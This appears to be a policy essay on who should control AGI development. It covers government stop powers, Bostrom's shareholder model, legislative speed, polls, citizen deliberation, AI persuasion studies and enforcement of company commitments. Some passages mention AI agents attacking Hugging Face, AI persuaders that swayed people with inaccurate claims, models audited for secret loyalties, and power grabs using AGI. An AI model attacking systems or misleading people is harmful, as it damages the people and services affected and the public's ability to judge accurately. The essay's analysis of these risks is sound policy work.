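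Sacks fears censorship more than a coup. He expects Democrats to create a department that reviews every frontier model and won't approve one until the company has dealt with the department's concerns. He predicts that those concerns will include "disinformation" and dissent, and that the result will be a surveillance and censorship state. He offers little evidence for this forecast about his political opponents, but an official who can block a model for being unsafe could indeed threaten to block it for its politics.

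The federal government can already put pressure on companies without a new department. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. Anthropic says it had about 90 minutes' warning and received no specifics. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the government lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Although Sacks worries about federal power, he defended the administration the day after the order.

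This episode supports the fear of state power, but it also suggests that leaving stop authority out of the law doesn't remove the danger, because officials improvised with a law written for another purpose. A statute that required evidence, written findings and court review would give a company more protection than it had in June.

A power to stop AI also differs from a power to use it, so a secretary who can halt a training run does not gain a loyal AI army. Private control does not remove the danger either, because Davidson and colleagues warn about senior officials in AI projects as well as in government. They recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and that projects audit their models for secret loyalties and share access to them with other parties. Wiblin would leave stop powers with the states, or at least let state attorneys general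 ask a court for a stop, so that the president's appointees are not the only people who can act.

But the two kinds of power can be hard to separate. Wiblin points out that hostile officials with wide discretion could extract political concessions from Anthropic while ignoring dangerous research.

The objection is much stronger against a project that the government runs itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether to have such a project but describes the checks it would need. These include a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to reject major decisions, pauses that junior staff as well as leaders could trigger, and plans for responding to an attempted power grab from inside. The checks would help as long as the president obeyed the law, but a president who controlled AGI and the armed forces might not have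 to obey it. The state-power argument therefore still applies to Forethought's proposal for governments to lead the first AGI project, even with several countries sharing control.

### Shareholders around the world

Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, offers the fullest alternative to both government ownership and closely held companies. Under his "open global investment" model, one or more corporations would develop AGI, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. He calls the model "very imperfect" but thinks it compares fairly well with the realistic options. He also points out that the world already roughly follows it, since anyone can buy shares in Alphabet or Meta.

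He describes an American version with a single company, AGI Corp. Private investors, pension funds and foreign governments, including those of rival powers, would own shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Ideally, charities and other bodies with a mission to benefit humanity would own a significant part of the company. Its board would meet more often than an ordinary board and have its own resources for internal oversight.

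The US government would still regulate AGI Corp, and could block unsafe products and halt development of more advanced models until they met safety standards. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. To make the promise credible, AGI Corp could put data centres in several countries and give foreign governments a technical veto. Suppose nine countries each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the American data centres, which keep running only if they receive messages from at least four countries. At least six countries would then have to withhold their messages to shut the data centres down.

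Bostrom relies on property law because courts and investors already understand it, whereas a new treaty body would have to earn their trust. Wealthy and powerful people who owned shares would have a reason to oppose a seizure of the company. Foreign rivals could invest in the leading project, which would give them slightly less reason to race against it. The company and the government would each have considerable power over the project, a kind of dual veto, so a president could not simply order AGI Corp to do what he wanted.

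The model could have a single company or several competing ones, and Bostrom doesn't choose between them. A single company could more easily pause for safety work because it would have no close rival. Having several companies would be closer to the present situation and would concentrate power less.

### How many votes a share buys

AGI Corp could sell shares with different voting rights. In Bostrom's illustration, every share carries a right to profits, but a class A share has one vote, a class B share has 10 and a class C share has 1,000. Anyone could buy class A shares. Only citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI could buy class B or C, and class C could include founders' shares for key parties.

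Bostrom does not say how many shares of each class there would be. Suppose there are a billion in total, divided as follows:

| Class | Number of shares | Share of profits | Number of votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 million | 90% | 900 million | 31.1% |
| B | 99 million | 9.9% | 990 million | 34.3% |
| C | 1 million | 0.1% | 1,000 million | 34.6% |

Class C shareholders would be entitled to only 0.1% of the profits but would have more votes than all class A shareholders combined. Ordinary investors could therefore own nearly all of AGI Corp and still lose every contested vote.

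If every share had one vote, influence would follow wealth. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence each, but asks what the alternative would give them. He compares the models using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates it at about 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. For an American government project, he assumes that all Americans have equal influence and everyone else has none. When a fraction p of people share something equally and the rest have nothing:

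Gini = 1 − p

With p at 0.042, the result is about 0.96. By this measure, a government project would be less equal than global shareholding, even if American democracy worked perfectly.

But the size of the smallest group that could outvote everyone else is a better measure of control than the Gini coefficient, which barely measures who can win a vote. If every American had an equal vote, that group would be just over half the population, or 2.1% of humanity. According to Bostrom, the richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth. Shares are probably more concentrated than wealth, so if each share carried one vote, roughly 1% of humanity could control AGI Corp. By this measure the American project spreads control more widely, although everyone in the controlling group would live in one country.

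Fund managers would also vote on behalf of many small investors. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about 25% of the votes in S&P 500 companies. Bostrom compares them to elected representatives, since in both cases many people hand their influence to a few. But citizens have equal votes when they choose representatives, whereas an investor with a thousand times as much money gives a fund manager a thousand times as many votes. Governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who cannot afford them and let those people decide how to vote, but the model wouldn't require them to.

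### Manhattan Project, CERN or Intelsat

Bostrom compares his model with three others, each based on a famous project from the twentieth century.

| Model | Who would be in control | Why Bostrom prefers open investment |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs | The US government | Other countries would have no share, power could become extremely concentrated, and taxpayers would have to fund it |
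| CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Several governments, which would run it jointly | It would be slow to set up, need a lot of public money, and struggle to keep secrets with staff from many countries |
| Intelsat, the satellite consortium | Member governments, with votes largely in proportion to investment and use | Private investors could not take part, and a treaty would take longer than a share sale |

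Open investment's advantage is clearest in comparison with a Manhattan Project for AGI. The original Manhattan Project was so secret that it escaped almost all democratic oversight. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and Harry Truman did not learn of it until he became president. AGI Corp would operate under company law with investors watching it, and the US government could still stop it.

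The comparison with CERN and Intelsat is closer. Bostrom grants that a project like CERN could be fairer to the rest of the world than an American one. An Intelsat for AGI might seem more legitimate to other countries than an American corporation, and those countries' profits would not be subject to American tax. He also notes that Intelsat did not prevent competition, since the Soviet Union and other socialist countries built a rival, Intersputnik. AGI Corp would not prevent competition either, unless governments also restricted its rivals.

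Bostrom's most persuasive argument against an international project is that current leaders and investors might never agree to it. This argument is about feasibility, and a model can be easy to adopt because the people who already have power give up little. Founders and early investors would keep or sell the stakes they acquired before anyone consulted the public.

Wide shareholding could also make it harder for elected governments to stop AGI. If pension funds around the world owned AGI Corp, a safety pause could cut the retirement savings of millions of voters. The investors who protected the company from seizure would have a similar reason to oppose the pause. If a later Congress wanted to tax the company much more heavily, it would have to contend with promises made by an earlier Congress, and perhaps with foreign governments able to switch off the company's data centres.

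Open investment could still work alongside democratic control if Congress kept the power to halt the company and set the rules for doing so before millions of people bought shares. Under those conditions, it would be a reasonable way to share profits and guard against nationalisation. But using it to decide whether to build AGI would give the most votes to the people with the most money to gain from building it.

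## Can voters and legislatures judge well and act in time?

Giving voters and legislatures a say over AGI makes sense only if they can judge well and act while the decision is still open. Supporters of a public veto, a law to slow or stop development, or a citizens' panel assume they can. Sceptics reply that AI improves within months while laws take years, and that most people know too little about AI to choose well.

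### Laws that take a year or more

METR estimates an AI model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In METR's January 2026 table, the time horizon was about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. By May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos at 16 hours or more, and it considers its tests unreliable beyond 16 hours.

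The horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that it was doubling about every four months. If a law takes L months from proposal to effect, and the horizon doubles every d months, the horizon grows in that time by a factor of:

growth = 2^(L/d)

| Law | Proposed | Approved | In effect | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Every 4 months |
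|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | Signed September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 times | 8 times |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | Passed June 2025, signed December | January 2027 | 9 times | 45 times |
| EU AI Act, enforcement against general-purpose models | April 2021 | Parliament voted March 2024 | August 2026 | About 500 times | Not applicable, since the faster pace began in 2024 |

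California took almost two years to bring a frontier AI law into force, counting from the introduction of SB 1047, a stricter bill that the legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Illinois joined California and New York in 2026 with SB 315. Europe's original 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, but lawmakers added them during negotiations, which shows that a slow legislature can still change course. Companies had to follow those rules from August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine them until August 2026.

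METR's tests are mostly software tasks, and a model that handles tasks eight times as long isn't eight times as dangerous. Not every law goes out of date as models improve, either. A duty to publish a safety framework applies to strong and weak models alike, though a fixed computing threshold can become outdated. California's SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The state had acted in time, but its law covered disclosure and incident reports and gave nobody the power to stop a test.

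Congress has been slower. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on September 9, 2026, and Amodei published his first essay on pacing AI three days later. Eleven weeks after that essay, Congress had passed no statute on frontier AI safety. Eleven weeks is a short time for a major law, and members spent much of it campaigning, so the delay is weak evidence of what Congress could do in an emergency. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, with little debate. Since an AI disaster might be irreversible, passing a law beforehand that lets officials act quickly would be better than legislating afterward.

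### Eighteen days in June

Officials did act quickly on June 12, 2026, when the export control order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, only days after launching them. SiliconANGLE reported in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) that the order covered even citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to DW, OpenAI also received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

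The government let Anthropic restore some access to Mythos 5 in late June, before general access began to return on July 1, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the June 30 letter that ended the restrictions, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export the models. The letter came 18 days after the order. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

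This disproves the claim that a government cannot keep up with AI companies. It is less clear that the order was democratic. Voters had elected the president whose appointee issued it, Congress had passed the export control law behind it, and Anthropic had to obey. But Congress had never debated whether the government should use that law to decide when Americans can use a chatbot, and Anthropic says officials gave the company no specifics. Voters therefore had little basis for judging whether the danger was real, or whether the government lifted the order because the danger had passed.

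An election can make up for some of this later, if voters find out what happened. A president who must act within hours cannot hold a debate first, and few people would want him to. Fast action is democratic if a legislature has said in advance when officials may take it, and if officials must explain themselves soon afterwards. Anthropic asked for much the same thing when it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

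### What Americans tell pollsters

In polls, most Americans say they want AI to develop more slowly and under firmer rules. In October 2026, 64% of adults told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's (2026) survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

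Such answers show which way people lean, but it costs them nothing to agree that something should be safer. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that studies AI policy, tried to make the choice harder. In June 2026 it asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies:

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
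| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Support for banning AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe ranged from 21% to 63%, depending on the alternative offered. Campaigners could truthfully claim either that nearly two-thirds of voters want a ban or that two-thirds reject one.

But these answers do not form a cycle, unlike those in the earlier example of a pause, a licence and a race. Mandatory standards beat both alternatives, so they would win whatever the order of the votes, as long as they were on the ballot. This should reassure anyone who fears that public opinion on AI is incoherent. An organiser could still get a ban, however, by leaving standards off the ballot.

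The institute found the same effect when it asked about local data centres. When the alternative to a ban was a data centre with no rules specific to AI, 57% supported the ban. Support fell to 38% when the alternative included safety standards and other protections, including worker retraining.

Eighty-two percent agreed that companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 8% disagreed. The figure probably overstates support, because respondents were asked whether they agreed with a statement, and people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. In September 2023, an earlier YouGov poll for the institute surveyed 1,118 Americans. Vox reported in *AI that’s smarter than humans?* that 63% of voters said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. The poll also presented five versions of the argument that America must build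 it before China does, and most respondents rejected each one.

By September 2026 opinion on China looked different, at least when pollsters asked about AI in general. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of the 2,051 adults in a CBS News and YouGov survey thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, but also wanted to slow AI development down. The United States can do both only if China slows down too, or if the American lead is large enough to give some of it up. Legislators may therefore have to choose between two goals that survey respondents could support together.

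Voters are also divided over who should oversee AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 Fox News poll in which 28% of 1,001 registered voters chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Although the industry was the most common single answer, the three government answers add up to 61%. This is consistent with an AI Policy Institute poll that offered only two choices, in which government-led standards beat company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Neither poll shows clear support for any one branch of government.

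The polls are less consistent about age. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Yet in an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The questions differed, which may explain part of the gap. The AI Policy Institute used an online panel that people sign up for themselves. Pew Research Center warned in 2024 that such panels can be especially misleading about young adults, so the institute's age figures deserve less trust than its overall ones.

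None of this shows that the public understands AGI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 adults and described Americans' knowledge of AI as broad but not deep. Few considered themselves experts, and 44% had used AI little or not at all. In the ABC poll, 33% saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction, but that figure measures worry and doesn't show how many of them have weighed the arguments.

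### AI in the November 2026 elections

Elections are a tougher test than polls, because voters must weigh an issue against everything else they care about. In exit polls in November 2026, voters most often named the economy as their most important issue, followed by the state of democracy (CBS News, 2026). *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reported that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, and that large majorities in every Senate battleground opposed having one nearby. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, made data centres central to their campaigns.

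The local ballot measures are weaker evidence of a national mood than their number suggests. Of the roughly 33 restrictive measures that passed, 21 were in Ohio, according to the libertarian Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), which opposes a national ban. The measures also ranged from bans to zoning and approval rules.

The midterms showed that AI can be a vote-winning issue when its local harms are visible, but not what voters want done about AGI, because almost no one could vote on that. Someone who voted for a Democrat because of grocery prices also helped elect a Congress more likely to consider a pause, whether or not she wanted one. In the AP-NORC poll, few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, so many voters probably couldn't have expressed a view on it by choosing a party. Spending by AI companies and their investors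 also makes the results harder to interpret.

### What deliberation changes

Polls and elections mostly record what people think before they have had help studying a question. Deliberation experiments test what happens when people get information and time to talk. In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, health care and other divisive subjects. A comparison group of 844 answered the same questions but did not attend. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues reported in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) that participating Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on the most polarising proposals.

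Travel and expert panels are expensive, so researchers have tried to do some of the work with AI. In 2024 a team at Google DeepMind tested a system it called the Habermas machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues). It worked as follows:

1. Members of a small group in Britain each wrote down their opinion on a political question.
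2. A language model drafted several statements meant to express the group's common view.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system chose the one with the broadest predicted support.
4. Members criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The human mediators were not professionals, so the comparison doesn't show that the machine would do better than a skilled mediator.

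Both experiments are good evidence that ordinary people can discuss hard subjects without becoming more hostile. But people can agree on something false, and neither experiment tested whether participants became better at estimating a risk, which matters a great deal for AGI because experts disagree about the size of the danger. Whoever picks the experts and writes the briefing papers also has some control over the agenda. If Google DeepMind's system drafted a panel's conclusions on whether the company may train its next model, the losing side would have good reason to object.

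### A citizens' court in Cambridge

A city council has already asked laypeople to judge a technology on which scientists disagreed. In the 1970s biologists learned to join genetic material from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that it could create dangerous new microbes. In February 1976 Harvard placed a small classified notice in a Cambridge newspaper about renovating laboratory space, without mentioning recombinant DNA. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how several Harvard biologists objected to the plan and a local weekly put the dispute on its cover in June.

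The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had a long history of picking fights with Harvard, called public hearings for June 23 and July 7. At the second, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium. According to *Current Opinion*, an account by the left-wing scientific group Science for the People, the moratorium covered experiments that required the two highest levels of physical containment, P3 and P4. But Scheffler describes it as a halt to all recombinant DNA work in the city.

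The council also asked for a review board. In a letter of August 6 (City of Cambridge, 1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained why he had not filled it with scientists. The experts were divided, and he thought it would be hard to find any without fixed opinions. He also rejected a mixture of supporters and opponents, because they would have spent their time trying to win over the neutral members. He chose residents instead, and the letter lists a former mayor, a nun, a structural engineer, a nurse and a doctor among them. They could hire consultants with his approval and request documents from Harvard and MIT.

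The board met twice a week for four months, according to Cambridge Day. It worked as a kind of court and required proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city. Meanwhile, the council extended the moratorium by another three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

In January 1977 the board recommended that P3 research go ahead under the federal guidelines, with extra precautions. The most important was to use bacteria weakened so that they would rarely survive outside a laboratory. Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that the board's work was praised by both George Wald, a biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a biologist who supported it. The council extended the moratorium by a final 30 days.

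On February 7 the Cambridge City Council passed the *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by nine votes to none. Vellucci had first tried and failed to ban the research altogether. The ordinance prohibited the most dangerous experiments and set up a permanent committee to oversee the rest. Violators faced fines of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories. The ordinance passed about seven and a half months after the first hearing.

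A panel of laypeople learned a technical subject, earned the respect of both sides and gave elected officials advice that they turned into binding law. The rules didn't ruin local science, though some researchers went elsewhere to work. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert took gene-cloning experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory. In 1980 the biotechnology company Biogen chose Cambridge over nearby cities, partly because Cambridge had already had its fight over the rules. Scheffler argues that stable local rules helped the Boston area become the world's densest cluster of biotechnology firms.

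The city was worse at maintaining the rules. A 1978 ordinance accidentally repealed them, and by 1979 the oversight committee had lost too many members to operate. Biogen's application prompted the city to reinstate the rules.

Cambridge's review had several advantages that a public review of AGI would lack. The feared harm would start in a particular building, over which the city had clear authority. Federal guidelines already ranked experiments by danger and set precautions for each rank, whereas AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. The universities mostly stood to lose time and grants, not hundreds of billions of dollars. The technology also changed slowly enough for people to study it. If AI time horizons double every four months, they would grow almost fourfold during a review as long as Cambridge's.

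Even then, a local ban had limits. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* quotes Councillor Barbara Ackermann's warning that if scientists could not work in their laboratories, they would work "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. AGI developers could not train a frontier model in a basement, but they could move to another state or country.

The board also avoided the hardest question by deciding that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were outside its task and dealing only with public health. The research turned out to be much safer than many people feared, so the case can't show whether a similar board would have stopped something dangerous. Time's *Doomsday* described the final standards as only slightly stricter than the federal ones. One would expect that result from a wise board, but also from one that simply deferred to most scientists.

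### When AI argues better than people

The residents of Cambridge heard arguments from other people, but future voters will also hear them from AI systems, including some made by the companies seeking permission to build AGI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, that tested how much difference this could make. The researchers were mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

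In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. The debaters included four world champions, and they had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI average. In a test with real money, AI's effect on donations to Save the Children was about three times that of canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity.

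Speed and volume seem to explain most of the advantage. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to a debater's message length and writing speed, the number fell to about 12 and the advantage over debaters given extra coaching disappeared. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and listeners could hardly tell the difference.

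These effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A short-lived effect could still matter if a campaign reached voters in the last week before an election. But the study doesn't show that AI could swing an election, because its participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to chat with a stranger, whereas a campaign must first get people to talk to it.

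Even small shifts can matter because majority judgement depends on people making their mistakes independently. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters are each slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and judge independently, a large majority vote is almost certain to be right. With 1,001 voters who each have a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. If 100 of them follow the same AI adviser and it is wrong, that chance falls to about 37%, even though the other 901 are as reliable as before. Condorcet's result applies only to questions with a correct answer, such as whether an AI system can escape its developer's control. It doesn't apply to how much risk to accept, but voters need sound facts to decide that too.

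AI could also help voters. Grassroots groups could afford a skilled advocate, and a chatbot that stuck to accurate claims might leave people better informed than an ordinary political campaign does. Hackenburg and colleagues raise both possibilities but warn that developers could sway a vote by deciding which positions their models will argue for. In a referendum on AGI, developers would have an enormous stake in the result. A legislature could require political chatbots to write at human length and speed, which removed their advantage in the experiment, but it would have to pass that law before the campaign began.

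## What makes a public statement binding

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI safety, so what companies do about AGI depends largely on what they have promised and whether anyone can hold them to it. A company that breaks a promise can sometimes be taken to court, but more often it risks only embarrassment.

### Five questions to ask

Five questions show how far a statement binds the company that makes it:

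1. What act does it name?
2. By when must the company do it?
3. Who may change it?
4. Who can enforce it?
5. What follows a breach?

In his November essay, Amodei writes that he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He names an act, which most mission statements don't do, but he gives no date. He may well mean it, but the trigger is a change of mind among Anthropic's leaders, which outsiders can't check. He could also withdraw the sentence tomorrow, and nobody could sue him for ignoring it.

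The table gives typical answers for five kinds of statement.

| Statement | What act? | By when? | Who may change it? | Who can enforce it? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A remark in an interview | Usually none | Rarely stated | The speaker, at any time | Usually nobody, unless it was a lie that the law covers | Embarrassment |
| A company blog post | Sometimes a specific one | Sometimes a date | The company, at any time | Regulators, customers or investors, if it misled them | Bad publicity, and occasionally a court order or damages |
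| A safety framework that its author may amend | Tests and safeguards | Often before a model's release | The company, though California makes large developers publish the change | California's attorney general | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| A charter or an agreement with an attorney general | Mostly rules about who decides, and on what grounds | From a set date | The board and shareholders for a charter; both sides for an agreement | Shareholders with enough stock, or the attorney general | A court order |
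| A duty in statute | Whatever the legislature specified | A date in the law | The legislature | Whoever the law names | The penalty in the law |

Statements lower in the table are harder to escape, but they aren't always clearer. If a company writes in a blog post that it will publish its test results by June 1, anyone can check on June 2 whether it did. A duty in its charter to benefit humanity has more legal weight, but almost nothing the company does would clearly violate it.

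Most laws on public statements punish lies rather than broken promises. A company lies if it claims to have tested a model when it hasn't, but if it promises to test every model and later changes its mind, it has lied only if it never meant to keep the promise. Contract law enforces promises, but generally only those made in exchange for something, and the public gave OpenAI nothing in exchange for its charter. Donors and shareholders gave money, so they have better claims.

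### Musk's claim that OpenAI broke a charitable trust

A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient accepts it on those terms. The plaintiff, normally a state attorney general acting for the public, must prove that the trust exists and that the people in charge used the property for something else.

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's founding mission this way. He helped to start OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. In February 2024 he sued in a California state court. He dropped that case and sued again in federal court in August. The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026, and dealt with three claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026):

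- OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, breached a charitable trust by moving the nonprofit's staff and intellectual property into a for-profit business.
- They unjustly enriched themselves by doing so.
- Microsoft, which invested $13 billion in OpenAI, aided and abetted the breach.

Musk wanted the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026) reports. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit business.

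To win on the first claim, Musk had to show that his gifts had created a trust. His lawyers cited 2015 messages in which he told Altman that governance was "critical" to his decision to give. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his gifts had no conditions specific enough to create one. Musk also had to show that OpenAI had violated the trust when it restructured and its nonprofit board lost sole control of the business (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

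The jury didn't reach either question, because it found that Musk had sued too late. A plaintiff has three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk couldn't sue over any harm he knew about, or should have known about, before the cut-off date for each claim. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* lists the dates as August 2021 for the trust claim, August 2022 for unjust enrichment and November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft, which Musk added later.

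Musk said he realised what had happened only in late 2022, around the time of Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI. If the jurors had believed him, all three claims would have been filed in time. But OpenAI had created its for-profit subsidiary and taken its first $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, and The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* notes that both events were public knowledge.

On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, all nine jurors sided with OpenAI. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted it and dismissed every claim, including the one against Microsoft.

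As a result, no court has decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust or whether OpenAI broke it. The verdict also leaves open whether a donor to a nonprofit AI company may bring such a case. The jury did not reach OpenAI's argument that Musk had forfeited his claims by trying to hire its staff for a rival. The judge had kept most discussion of AI safety out of the trial, so even a win for Musk would have revealed little about OpenAI's safety promises.

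Both sides overstated the result. The jurors decided only that Musk had sued too late, but OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the result confirmed that the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk complained that he had lost on "a calendar technicality" and insisted that Altman and Brockman had plainly stolen a charity. He was right that nobody had ruled on the merits, but that also meant the trial hadn't proved his accusation.

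Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact and she saw substantial evidence for the jury's answer. In the summer, Musk's company xAI took OpenAI to the Ninth Circuit in a separate case about trade secrets, which couldn't revive the charity claims.

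The deadline for suing can make a mission hard to enforce, because a company can move away from its founding purpose in small steps over many years. A donor who sues after the first step may not yet have much of a case, but the deadline may have passed by the time the change is obvious.

### What OpenAI agreed with two attorneys general

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, declined to join Musk's lawsuit. By the time of the trial, he and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had already won concessions of their own. OpenAI is based in California and incorporated in Delaware, so both officials supervise its charitable assets, and either could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. In October 2025 Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Jennings issued a statement that she did not object. The terms covered the foundation's power to choose the directors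 of the business and its safety committee's power to require precautions or halt a release. The other main terms were:

- When the directors of the business deal with safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' returns.
- The safety committee's chair does not sit on the board of the business but may attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive.
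- OpenAI gives advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

OpenAI also told Bonta that it would stay in California.

OpenAI wrote the rule about safety and security into its certificate of incorporation, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*. That makes the rule much stronger than a blog post, because the directors now have a legal duty that shareholders cannot complain about. But somebody has to decide what counts as a safety issue. The directors could treat a model's release date as a commercial matter and its resistance to hackers as a security matter, although each affects the other.

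The power to halt a release has a different weakness. The agreement does not say when the committee must use it. Even if the committee approved every model for ten years, and might be doing its job badly, it would not have broken this term.

These agreements give elected officials more direct influence over a frontier developer than most American laws do. Voters in Delaware and California elect their attorneys general and could replace one who let OpenAI ignore its commitments. But the officials gained this influence because OpenAI, unusually, began as a charity. A company that had always been a business would have had no charitable assets for them to protect.

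### A mission that only shareholders can enforce

Anthropic has always been a business, so its mission depends more heavily on its status as a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. The company must report on its progress at least every two years, but no independent auditor has to check the report.

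Only shareholders can sue the directors for failing to strike this balance. In an unlisted company, they must own at least 2% of the shares, alone or as a group. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough if that is less than 2%. Anthropic's listing on November 19, 2026 therefore made it much easier for shareholders to sue over its mission. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the offering valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion, and its shares closed at $97.17 on the first day. A 2% stake would cost about $30 billion, but a small charity could raise the $2 million needed to buy roughly 20,600 shares. OpenAI was still unlisted at the time of the Musk verdict, when it was valued at $852 billion, so suing its directors would have required a stake worth about $17 billion.

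Getting into court is much easier than winning. The law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal stake in it, even if they put profit first. A shareholder would have to prove something like bad faith, a conflict of interest, or a failure to consider the public benefit at all. Judges also have very few cases to guide them. Etsy, the online marketplace, gave legal uncertainty as one reason for not becoming a public benefit corporation in 2017.

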